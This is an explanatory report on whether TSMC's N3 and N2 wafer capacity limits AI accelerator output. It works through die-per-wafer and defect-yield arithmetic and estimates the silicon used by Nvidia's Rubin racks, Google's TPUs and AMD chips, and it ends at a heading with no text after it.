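# Leading-edge logic wafer capacity as a limit on AI accelerators

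## What leading-edge wafers are and when they limit output

A leading-edge wafer is a 300 mm disc of silicon on which a manufacturer makes chips with the most advanced process it runs in volume. Each wafer holds many copies of a chip, which the manufacturer cuts apart into dies. An AI accelerator is a chip package for training or running AI models. It contains one or more logic dies, which do the computing, with stacks of memory beside them. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of their logic dies, on production lines that also make chips for smartphones, PCs, servers and network equipment.

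Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data release from a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that the main shortages through 2025 were first in packaging, which joins logic to memory, and then in memory. In 2026 the main accelerator families all moved to TSMC's 3nm generation, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Wafers then became a possible next limit.

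### From blank wafer to working server

Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank, polished wafer enters the factory. Machines deposit a thin film on it, coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating, etch away the exposed or unexposed parts and polish the surface flat. They repeat this cycle many times, first to form the transistors and then to lay the metal wiring above them. The industry calls this whole process the front end. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

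The back end covers cutting, packaging and testing. Testers first probe the finished wafer to find which dies work, because a faulty die would waste the expensive memory attached to it later. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, comes from other companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and must arrive before packaging can start.

TSMC's packaging method for accelerators is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) described the steps in what was then the main variant. TSMC makes an interposer, a piece of silicon with fine wiring on top, copper columns running down into it and no transistors. Bonding machines place the tested logic dies and the HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that joins them. Resin fills the gaps and encases the dies. TSMC then turns the assembly over, grinds the interposer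 down to about 100 micrometres to expose the copper columns, adds larger solder bumps and cuts the wafer into individual packages. Each package goes onto a substrate, which connects it to a circuit board.

After a final test, a server maker mounts the package on a board with a host processor, network chips, power supplies and cooling. The last step is getting the system to work in a data centre. Large cloud companies brought Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the earlier Grace Blackwell systems took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

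Manufacturing takes much longer. According to the American trade association ECIA, chips take from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months to make, depending on complexity. For accelerators, Epoch AI assumes that the logic dies are made about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about 8 weeks before, though it uses 12 weeks for logic in the quarterly data behind its components explorer. Under either modelling assumption for logic, extra wafers that TSMC starts today add almost nothing to the current quarter's shipments.

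### Node names and the appeal of newer nodes

Chipmakers group their processes into generations called nodes. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, also called 5nm, 3nm and 2nm, and each has several variants. In late 2026, "leading edge" usually means N3 and N2, although Epoch AI's estimates of wafer use also include N5.

The nanometre figures are labels that once followed a real dimension of the transistor but no longer do. TSMC plans volume production of its next node, A14 (for 14 angstroms, or 1.4nm), in 2028. If the names were lengths, going from 2nm to 1.4nm would roughly double the number of transistors in a given area. The actual gain in density is close to 20%, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The labels also differ between companies. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) counts Intel's Panther Lake, a laptop processor,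 as a 2nm device, while Intel calls the process 18A.

Designers want newer nodes for two reasons. One is room. A lithography machine can expose only about 850 square millimetres at once, the reticle limit, so a designer who has reached that size can add transistors to a die only by packing them more densely. The other is electricity. On the July 2026 call TSMC said that A14 would run 10–15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed. A designer who takes the whole benefit as lower power gets roughly 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations from each unit of energy that the logic consumes. That matters a great deal to a data centre with a fixed power supply. (These are TSMC's targets for a process not yet in production, and they leave out the power that memory and networking draw.)

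### Why TSMC makes nearly all of these chips

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 90% of the world's advanced-node production, which is the relevant share for accelerators. Other published shares are lower because they cover broader markets. The market researcher TrendForce reported a record 72.5% for the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, 2026), but that is TSMC's share of foundry revenue at all nodes, including old ones. The research firm IDC (2026) forecast a 44% share for 2026, but its market also includes companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips.

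Chip designers cannot easily move from TSMC to another foundry. They have to learn the new process, build test chips on it and work with the foundry while it prepares capacity, which by TSMC's account takes about five years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, stressed this difficulty to analysts in July 2026, but he was answering a question about competitors and had an incentive to do so. Still, Samsung and Intel both had 2nm-class products on sale in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, though these were a phone chip and a laptop chip. Packaging also makes it harder to leave TSMC. As Patel and colleagues pointed out, a leading foundry can make the interposer itself and already has the logic dies, whereas an independent packaging company has to buy interposers from a foundry.

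As a result, competing products share the same production lines. Wei told an analyst in July that GPUs, CPUs and other accelerators were all at TSMC and used the same kind of leading-edge technology. In the third quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and N2 another 8%, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. High-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, accounted for 68% of the company's revenue and smartphones for 21%.

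### The smallest input sets the output

An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and a place on a packaging line, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. For a single product over a given period, this gives a simple formula:

**Finished accelerators = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per package), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) and packaging slots.**

The binding input is the one that is enough for the fewest accelerators. Suppose a hypothetical accelerator needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot, and that in one month its maker can obtain 2,000 good dies, 9,600 stacks and 1,400 packaging slots. The dies are enough for 1,000 accelerators, the memory for 1,200 and the packaging for 1,400. The supply of dies therefore limits output to 1,000, and doubling packaging capacity would not increase it.

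| Monthly supply (invented) | Dies suffice for | HBM suffices for | Packaging suffices for | Output | Binding input |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,000 | Logic dies |
| 50% more dies | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | HBM |
| 50% more dies and a third more HBM | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1,400 | Packaging |

If the supply of dies then increases by 50%, output rises by only 20%, because HBM becomes the limit and 600 dies are left without memory. If the supply of HBM also increases by a third, packaging becomes the limit.

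In practice, the inputs enter production at different times, so a company can hold finished dies that still lack other inputs. At the end of the third quarter of 2025, for example, some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had used logic wafers but not yet any packaging or HBM, according to Epoch AI. Accelerators also need inputs besides these three, such as substrates. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for additional substrate capacity.

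Companies also plan the inputs together, so several can look scarce at once. Chiam and colleagues noted that TSMC sizes its CoWoS packaging capacity with the N3 shortage in mind, since packaging lines are of no use without wafers to fill them. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, an article in the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes, that 3nm wafers, 2nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply in September 2026. Accelerators differ in how much of each input they need, so one company may be waiting for memory while another waits for wafers.

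### Three meanings of "constrained"

The industry calls a line "constrained" when it is full, when AI firms can still win wafers on it from other buyers, and when AI firms can get no more wafers from it. Wafers set a hard limit on accelerator output only in the last case.

A production line is full when the manufacturer has a buyer for every wafer it can process. IDC described N3 this way in March 2026, citing sustained full utilisation. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of the year, which is possible because utilisation is measured against a line's rated capacity and TSMC was producing more than that. But the wafers on a full line may be for phone chips rather than AI accelerators. TSMC's advanced lines were already busy in 2024 and 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the world's N3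 and N5 wafer capacity for their accelerators.

That low share is why Epoch AI called logic wafers a "softer constraint" in those years. Accelerator designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers instead of waiting for new factories, though price alone doesn't decide who gets them. Wei says TSMC works out the division of wafers with its customers, and he has ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold price rises. Chen reported, from supply-chain sources, that Amazon's chip unit Annapurna had obtained more 3nm capacity even while it was in short supply. Those wafers may have come from another accelerator designer, so Chen's report doesn't show that AI firms as a group could get more.

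As AI takes up more of a line, its buyers can gain less by displacing other customers. Buyers with 11% of the wafers could in principle get nine times as many by displacing everyone else, while buyers with 60% could get at most 1.7 times as many. In Chiam and colleagues' model, AI chips of all kinds, including host processors and network chips, take up just under 60% of N3 output in 2026.

Wafer capacity is a hard limit only if TSMC cannot raise total output in time and AI firms cannot get the remaining wafers, either because no other buyers are left or because TSMC will not take wafers from them. There is good evidence that TSMC could not raise total output. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues blamed a lack of cleanroom, the filtered factory floor that must exist before tools can go in. By early December Wei was blaming the tools. At a ceremony in Arizona he told customers "I don't have any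 more wafers to share with you" and pointed out executives from the toolmakers ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). He was joking about a real delay. But he was addressing customers as a group, so his remark leaves open whether an accelerator designer could still take wafers from a phone maker.

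Most other statements about the shortage are even vaguer. In June, Wei said that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributed the industry's record second-quarter revenue partly to "continued supply constraints" in advanced processes. In October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑. These statements are consistent with full production lines, but they don't show whether AI firms could still displace other buyers.

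Whether wafers limit output also depends on the period. Within a single quarter, almost any full line is a hard constraint, because wafers that TSMC reassigns to an accelerator today take three months or more to become finished products. Over a year, TSMC can raise accelerator output by reassigning wafers, even if the total number of wafers stays the same. Over several years, it can build and equip new factories.

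## How many accelerators one wafer yields

Whether TSMC reassigns existing wafers to AI or adds new ones, the number of extra accelerators depends on how many working dies each wafer yields. For dies near the maximum size, a reasonable estimate is about 29 defect-free dies per wafer, enough for 14 accelerators with two dies each. The number of dies that fit on a wafer is a matter of geometry and is fairly certain. The defect rate is less certain, because TSMC has shown only relative curves for N3 and N2.

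### Fitting dies on a wafer

Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so the dies at the edge are incomplete and useless. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use a standard estimate of the number of whole dies:

**N = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)**

N is the number of whole dies, d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and S is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies, where πd is the wafer's circumference and √(2S) is the diagonal of a square die.

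A 300 mm wafer has the area of 88.4 dies of 800 mm² each. Loss at the edge alone takes away the equivalent of 23.6 dies, more than a quarter of the silicon, which leaves about 65 whole dies.

Real counts differ a little. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which lowers the estimate to about 62. An 800 mm² die also can't be square, because it would measure 28.3 mm on each side and the standard exposure field is only 26 by 33 mm (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025, *CATCH*, a model of chip costs). Making the die rectangular should barely change the count. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared such formulas with exact counts and found that the average of a die's width and height captures the effect of its shape. That average is 28.4 mm for a die of 26 by 30.8 mm, compared with 28.3 mm for the square.

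### Losses to defects

A stray particle or a patterning error can ruin a die. Suppose that defects land independently and at random, and that a single one is fatal. The share of dies without any defect then follows the Poisson formula:

**Y = exp(−A·D)**

Y is the yield, A is the die area in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre. A·D is therefore the average number of defects per die.

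At an assumed density of 0.1 defects per cm², an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45% of dies have none. Of the 65 candidates, about 29 are flawless, enough for 14 accelerators with two dies each. The wafer yields that many only because testers find the bad dies before packaging. If TSMC paired untested dies, both would be flawless in only 20% of packages, and the wafer would yield six or seven accelerators.

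Much less of the wafer is lost when it is used for phone chips of about 100 mm². About 640 fit on a wafer, and at the same defect density 90% of them, or about 579, are flawless. A similar number of defects fall on the dies in both cases, but they waste far more area when the dies are large. About 52 defects fall on the 65 accelerator dies and ruin 36 of them, with a total area of about 29,000 mm². About 64 fall on the 640 phone dies and ruin 61, with a total area of only 6,100 mm². After edge and defect losses, flawless dies cover 82% of the phone wafer's area and 33% of the accelerator wafer's.

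The gap widens quickly as defects become more common:

| Assumed defects per cm² | Flawless 800 mm² dies per wafer | Two-die packages | Flawless 100 mm² dies per wafer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 44 (67%) | 22 | 609 (95%) |
| 0.1 | 29 (45%) | 14 | 579 (90%) |
| 0.2 | 13 (20%) | 6 | 524 (82%) |
| 0.5 | 1 (2%) | 0 | 388 (61%) |

Designers can avoid some of this loss by dividing a large die into smaller ones. Graening and colleagues modelled an 800 mm² processor at 3nm, and the cheapest version they tried had nine dies of about 88 mm² each. But smaller dies need extra circuits to communicate with each other, and they take longer to assemble.

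The Poisson formula is slightly too pessimistic, because real defects tend to cluster. When several land on the same die, they leave others clean. The negative binomial model, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer for this reason in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, adds a clustering parameter, α:

**Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)**

A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson yield. Du and colleagues use values between 1 and 8 for older processes, from 65nm to 28nm. These values would give the same wafer 30 to 36 flawless large dies instead of 29, so the choice of model matters much less than the defect density.

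### What is known about defects at N3 and N2

At a symposium in April 2025, TSMC showed a chart comparing N2's defect density with that of N3, N5 and N7. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, TSMC said that N2 had a lower defect density than the other three at the same stage, two quarters before mass production. The article itself describes the chart less favorably, with N2's curve starting above N5's and then closely following N3's. The chart has no absolute figures, so it can't be used to find a value for D.

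The older N7 node had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began, and N5 later did better than N7 at the same point in its development, according to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*. That makes 0.1 defects per cm² plausible for a mature node. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) assumes this value for Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator from the N5 family. *Theseus* (2024), a design study of wafer-sized chips, also assumes it.

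Graening and colleagues are much more pessimistic, assuming 0.5 defects per cm² at 3nm and treating 70% of the die's area as vulnerable. With those values, a wafer would yield only about 4 flawless 800 mm² dies under the Poisson formula, or 11 if defects cluster strongly (α = 2). However, they use the same defect density for every node from 40nm to 3nm, so it is weak evidence about N3 in particular.

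N3 also had yield problems at first, in its N3B variant, as Chiam and colleagues recount. Customers adopted the node more widely only with N3E, a relaxed version with far fewer EUV layers. The new accelerators use N3E or the later N3P, so N3B's problems are a poor guide to their yield. The assumption of 0.1 may still be too low for a large new die, or too high for a process in production since 2023.

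### Selling dies that have defects

A die doesn't have to be flawless to be useful. A GPU contains many copies of the same core, so its maker can switch off a broken core and sell the rest. In the H100 each core covers about 6 mm² of an 814 mm² die. Kundu and colleagues calculated that a wafer's 59 defects would disable at most 361 mm² of cores, less than 1% of the silicon. (They counted 72 dies per wafer, while the formula above gives 63.)

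This is a best case, because a defect can also hit circuits that have no spare copy. Suppose that half of an 800 mm² die consists of cores with spares and that any defect in the other half ruins the die. At 0.1 defects per cm², 67% of dies would be usable, or 44 per wafer instead of 29. Two spare cores would be enough for nearly all of these dies, since fewer than 1% of dies would have three or more defects in the repairable half. Adding many more spares would achieve little, because every spare takes up silicon and Liu and colleagues found that each one raised yield by less than the one before.

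Epoch AI estimates that 50–85% of dies on advanced nodes pass testing, with large dies towards the lower end. These yields are higher than the Poisson formula gives, probably because of salvage. At a 50% yield, a wafer would supply 16 two-die packages.

A few of those packages then fail during assembly, and TSMC has to discard the good dies inside them. Epoch AI estimates that 95–99% of packages survive in the older form of CoWoS. The share is lower in CoWoS-L, the variant that Nvidia adopted for Blackwell. Its full conversion from accelerators to wafers is:

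**Wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

### Checking the estimate against SemiAnalysis's scenario

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues estimated how many more accelerators TSMC could make if weak phone sales freed some of its N3 wafers. They estimated smartphone wafer starts on N3 at 437,000 for the year. The table gives their results, along with wafer counts and accelerators per wafer calculated from those results. The freed wafers could go to either product, so the two columns are alternatives.

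| Smartphone wafers moved | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% (21,850) | about 0.1 million | 4.6 | about 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% (109,250) | about 0.7 million | 6.4 | about 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The TPU figure is almost exactly the 14 packages in the worked example. But the match could be a coincidence, because Chiam and colleagues don't give die sizes, dies per package or yields for their scenario. A smaller die with a lower yield would fit the figure just as well.

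For Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 GPU, the scenario implies six to seven chips per wafer, less than half the TPU figure of 14. The smaller case gives 4.6 Rubins per wafer and the larger case gives 6.4, but rounding accounts for the difference. "About 0.7 million" could mean anything from 0.65 to 0.75 million, or 5.9 to 6.9 Rubins per wafer. The same rate would give 0.13 to 0.15 million in the smaller case, which also rounds to 0.1 million. Rounding is too small to explain the gap between Rubin and the TPU.

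Low yield could explain a figure of 6.5 Rubins per wafer. If each Rubin had two 800 mm² dies, 6.5 Rubins would need 13 good dies out of 65, a yield of 20%. That corresponds to 0.2 defects per cm², assuming that defects don't cluster and that no defective dies are salvaged. A 20% yield is conceivable for a new product but far below Epoch AI's range. It would also be odd for Rubin to yield so poorly on N3P when the TPU did well on N3E, a closely related process.

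The package could also contain more than two dies' worth of silicon. At a 45% yield, the wafer's 29 good dies would make 6.5 Rubins if each Rubin needed the equivalent of four or five large N3 dies. Designers are putting more dies in each package, but going from two to four or five would be a big step.

Or SemiAnalysis may have counted companion chips. A Rubin system also uses N3 for its Vera host processors, the NVLink 6 switches that connect its GPUs, and the signal processors in its optical links. If the released wafers had to supply these as well, fewer would be left for GPUs. But companion chips are unlikely to explain the whole gap. At a 45% yield, the GPU dies for 6.5 two-die Rubins take up only 45% of a wafer, so the companion chips would have to use more silicon than the GPUs.

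A mixture of causes seems most likely. For example, a wafer would supply 6.6 two-die Rubins if die yield were 30%, 10% of packages were lost in assembly and a quarter of the wafers were set aside for companion chips. Many other combinations fit the published figures equally well.

On SemiAnalysis's figures, 100,000 extra N3 wafers would yield about 650,000 Rubins or 1.4 million TPUs, provided that memory and packaging were available. A forecast that applied the simple estimate of 14 accelerators per wafer to Rubin would overstate its output by a factor of two. These are counts of chips, not computing power, so they don't show that a wafer is better used for TPUs.

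### Higher yield as extra capacity

The supply of good dies is the number of wafers multiplied by the dies per wafer and the yield. A 10% relative rise in yield therefore adds as many good dies as 10% more wafers, without new cleanroom space or tools.

Large dies benefit most from a lower defect density. If TSMC cut defects from 0.1 to 0.08 per cm², the share of flawless 800 mm² dies would rise from 45% to 53%, and 100,000 wafers would produce as many good dies as 117,000 did before. For the 100 mm² phone chip, the same improvement would add only 2%. Salvage reduces the benefit because it already recovers some of the dies that fewer defects would save. In the example where half of the die has spares, the gain is 8% instead of 17%. If 85% of dies are already good, further improvement can increase the number of good dies by at most 18%.

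Defect densities usually fall quickly as a node enters mass production. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC says how quickly they fall depends on how many wafers it makes and how many different products it makes on them, because both help engineers find faults. Large AI orders on N3 should help by raising both numbers. A designer who moves early to N2 gets denser transistors but may have to accept more defects for a time.

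Improvements in packaging also help, and they take effect sooner because they apply to dies that TSMC has already made. If packaging yield rises from 90% to 95%, the same dies make nearly 6% more accelerators. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell's packaging had low yields until a change to one of the masks fixed the problem in late 2024.

### From wafer start to sale

Epoch AI allows one to four weeks to test and cut a finished wafer before packaging begins. For its component data, it assumes ten weeks from finished wafer to sale, with a range of 8 to 14. Its 12- and 16-week lags, mentioned earlier, cover the same stretch of production, so the timing is uncertain. If the lag is ten weeks, TSMC finished about 77% of the wafers used for one quarter's sales during the previous quarter.

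Those ten weeks don't include the time needed to make the wafer. If an N3 wafer takes 13 weeks, which is near the short end of ECIA's range and may be optimistic, it takes 23 weeks to get from blank wafer to sale. In that case, only wafers that TSMC started by late July 2026 could become accelerators sold that year.

Because of this delay, many of the extra accelerators in SemiAnalysis's scenario, which counts wafer starts for all of 2026, would have reached customers in 2027. TSMC also can't turn a half-finished phone wafer into an accelerator wafer, because the phone chip's circuits are already on it. By 12 March, when SemiAnalysis published the scenario, about a fifth of the year's phone wafers had probably entered production. To move 25% of the annual total, TSMC would have had to reassign about 31% of the remaining wafers.

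Nvidia's inventory further delays the effect of a wafer shortage on its sales, because the company can keep shipping chips from inventory for a while after wafers run short. In late January 2026 it held $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones, valued at cost and including products other than accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished accelerators had already reached packaging.

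## Why each AI system uses more leading-edge silicon

A wafer makes half as many accelerators if each needs two large dies instead of one. Nvidia went from one large die per GPU in Hopper (2022) to two in Blackwell (2024). Rubin (2026) also has two, but they are made on N3 lines instead of N5 lines. The host processors and switches in a Rubin rack also need N3, which brings the total to at least 2,000 mm² of N3 silicon per GPU. However, Rubin does 1.6 to 3.5 times as much computation as Blackwell with about the same area, so customers need less silicon for the same work.

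### Compute dies by product

In July 2026 NVIDIA described Rubin as two dies at the reticle limit, joined by a fast link and containing 336 billion transistors. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at around 800 mm². Blackwell had the same basic layout, according to *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026). The main difference is that Rubin moves its input and output circuits onto separate small dies, called chiplets, which bring its total area to somewhat more than 1,600 mm².

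Google's eighth TPU generation comes in two versions, both made on TSMC's N3 family of processes, according to Tom's Hardware. The TPU 8i, for running models, has two compute dies and an input-output chiplet, while the TPU 8t, for training, is smaller (heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*). The evidence that the older TPU v7 has two compute chiplets is weaker, because it comes from a sample report on Google's developer site that a language model appears to have written.

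| Accelerator | Year | Node | Large compute dies per package | Their total area | Basis for die count |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | 2022 | N5 family | 1 | 814 mm² | Academic study |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | N5 family | 2 | about 1,600 mm² | Analyst |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | N3P | 2 | about 1,600 mm² | Company |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, as shown in March 2026 | 2027 | N3 family | 4 | about 3,200 mm² | Company presentation |
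| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, as reported since | 2027 | N3 family | 2 | about 1,600 mm² | Analyst, press |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | N3E | probably 2 | – | Weak web source |
| Google TPU 8i | 2026 | N3 family | 2 | – | Press |
| Google TPU 8t | 2026 | N3 family | – | – | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2026 | N3P | – | – | – |
| AMD MI350 | 2025 | N3 family | several smaller dies | – | – |
| AMD MI400 | 2026 | N2 and N3 | several smaller dies | – | Analyst |

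(A dash means that there is no reliable figure. The areas leave out input-output chiplets.)

Google announced two more versions on 9 November 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The 8i Max puts two chips on one package for work with long inputs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. If each of those chips is a full TPU 8i, the package holds four compute dies.

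### The change to Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra was supposed to be the next big increase in silicon per package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented it at the company's March 2026 conference with four compute dies of 800 mm² each, twice as many as Rubin has, and availability from the second half of 2027 (heise online's *Kyber Rack*).

That design has probably changed. On 1 April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a finding by Taiwan's Commercial Times that foundry planning still assumed two dies. At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version because it would be too hard to manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. The two-die package would also carry 8 HBM stacks instead of 16.

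Nvidia has neither confirmed nor clearly denied this. In July, after a further report that its new Kyber rack would slip to 2028, Nvidia said only, "Our roadmap is intact." *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) pointed out that this could mean the original roadmap or a revised one. Huang then promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems without addressing the delay (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). A forecast of wafer demand should therefore assume two dies per Rubin Ultra, with four as the less likely case.

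Switching Rubin Ultra from four dies to two does little to reduce demand for wafers, because the two-die version has about half the computing power. A customer who wants a fixed amount of computation has to buy twice as many packages, which contain the same number of dies in total. Wccftech expects Nvidia to compensate for the smaller package by putting four two-die GPUs on the circuit board of each server in the Kyber rack. A Kyber rack would then have 144 packages and 288 compute dies, twice as many of each as today's rack.

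Four-die packages may still arrive later. In November 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for 2028 with more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the small arithmetic units in its GPUs. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, infers from that number that the package has four dies. This is reasonable, because three would probably be too few. Rubin's two dies have 224 larger blocks of cores in total. If each block contains 128 CUDA cores, as in earlier generations, the two dies have about 28,700 cores, and three such dies would have about 43,000. But Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*, notes that Nvidia designed Rubin HPC mainly for scientific and engineering simulation, so it is weak evidence about the company's next AI product.

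### How packages outgrow the reticle limit

The reticle limit applies to each die, not the whole package, so designers can place several dies side by side and connect them through the wiring layer underneath. TSMC can make that layer larger than one exposure can cover by joining several exposures or, in CoWoS-L, by embedding small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies meet.

According to 张's *台积电法说会*, Wei said on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call that packages with 5 times the reticle area were in volume production with very good yields, and that versions with 9 and 14 times the reticle area were in development. At 850 mm² per reticle, those sizes are about 4,250, 7,650 and 11,900 mm².

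Much of this space is for memory. If each HBM stack covers about 100 mm² and each 800 mm² compute die comes with four stacks, as in Rubin, one die with its memory takes 1,200 mm², ignoring gaps and chiplets. A five-reticle package would then have room for three dies, a nine-reticle package for six and a 14-reticle package for nine. At 29 flawless dies per wafer, each wafer would supply enough dies for only three nine-die accelerators.

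The same arithmetic may explain what happened to Rubin Ultra. Four 800 mm² dies and 16 memory stacks need at least 4,800 mm², or 5.6 reticles, which is larger than any package now in production. Two dies and eight stacks need 2,400 mm² and fit easily.

Cost may stop designers before they reach these limits. By area, a 300 mm wafer could hold fewer than six 14-reticle packages, and the real number would be lower because large rectangles fit badly on a disc. To keep these costs down, TSMC is developing CoPoS, a packaging method that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel.

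Designers can also use packaging from companies other than TSMC. Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*, relays a report that Google has chosen Intel's packaging for its ninth-generation TPU. That would reduce demand for TSMC's packaging, but the TPU would need just as much logic silicon.

### The simultaneous move to N3

Nvidia used the N5 family for both Hopper and Blackwell, so when it went from one die to two per package, the second die was also made on N5 lines. With Rubin, Nvidia moved both dies to N3 at once. Other designers moved to N3 at nearly the same time. Chiam and colleagues report that TPU v7 was already in production on N3E in 2025 and that AMD had adopted N3 for the MI350X. The first Trainium3 wafers were due to start in early 2026, with a large increase in output expected in the second half. Meta's MTIA accelerators were following in smaller numbers.

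The timing probably has to do with die size. Large dies lose the most to defects, so their designers have good reason to let phone makers use a new node first. By 2026, N3 was mature enough for dies near the reticle limit.

Rubin's full effect on N3 demand comes after 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins over the year, because Blackwell's supply chain was more mature. Replacing a Blackwell with a Rubin later moves about 1,600 mm² of demand from N5 to N3.

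AMD's MI400 is the first of the main accelerators to use N2, but only for its compute dies. Its other logic dies stay on N3. A likely reason is that input-output circuits shrink less on a new node than compute circuits do, so they benefit less from the expensive N2 wafers. Each MI400 needs wafers from both nodes, so a shortage of either would delay production.

### Silicon in the rest of the rack

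Nvidia sells most of its latest GPUs as complete racks. The current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera host processors and 36 NVLink 6 switches, all made on N3.

Chu and colleagues report that Vera has a compute die at the reticle limit, with its memory controllers and input-output circuits on separate chiplets. Each NVLink switch is a single die, so it can't be larger than about 850 mm², though it may be much smaller. Those facts are enough for a rough estimate:

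| Chip | Dies per rack | Assumed area of each | N3 area per rack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rubin compute dies | 144 | 800 mm² | 115,200 mm² |
| Vera compute dies | 36 | 800 mm² | 28,800 mm² |
| NVLink 6 switches | 36 | 0–850 mm² | 0–30,600 mm² |
| **Total** | | | **144,000–174,600 mm²** |
| **Per GPU** | | | **2,000–2,425 mm²** |

The companion chips thus add 25–52% to the 1,600 mm² in the GPU's own compute dies. The lower end is certainly too low because it excludes the switches' area. Even the upper end omits the chiplets in Rubin and Vera and the chips that connect the rack to the rest of the data centre.

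If all these dies yield like the 800 mm² die in the earlier example, which gave 29 good dies per wafer, a rack needs 6.2 to 7.4 N3 wafers. That is 10 to 12 GPUs per wafer, compared with 14 when counting only the GPU dies. Companion chips would take 20–33% of the wafers, which is consistent with the earlier assumption of a quarter.

Ethernet networking adds little large-die area. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch has a main die surrounded by eight input-output chiplets and handles 102.4 terabits per second. Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second of external network bandwidth, so one switch has enough bandwidth for 64 GPUs. Even a network with several layers of switches needs only a few per rack. The signal processors at both ends of the optical links, which move to 3nm with Rubin, are small but numerous.

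Some of Nvidia's other chips are not made on N3. Its BlueField-4 network processor reuses the large die from Grace, the host processor before Vera. Samsung makes the Groq 3 LPU, an accelerator for producing text quickly, on its 4nm lines, and the chip uses no HBM, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) in *Nvidia*. One rack holds 256 of these dies, each near the reticle limit, and uses none of Nvidia's share of TSMC's wafers. The relief is temporary because Nvidia plans to make the next full generation on N3P.

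### The logic dies under the memory

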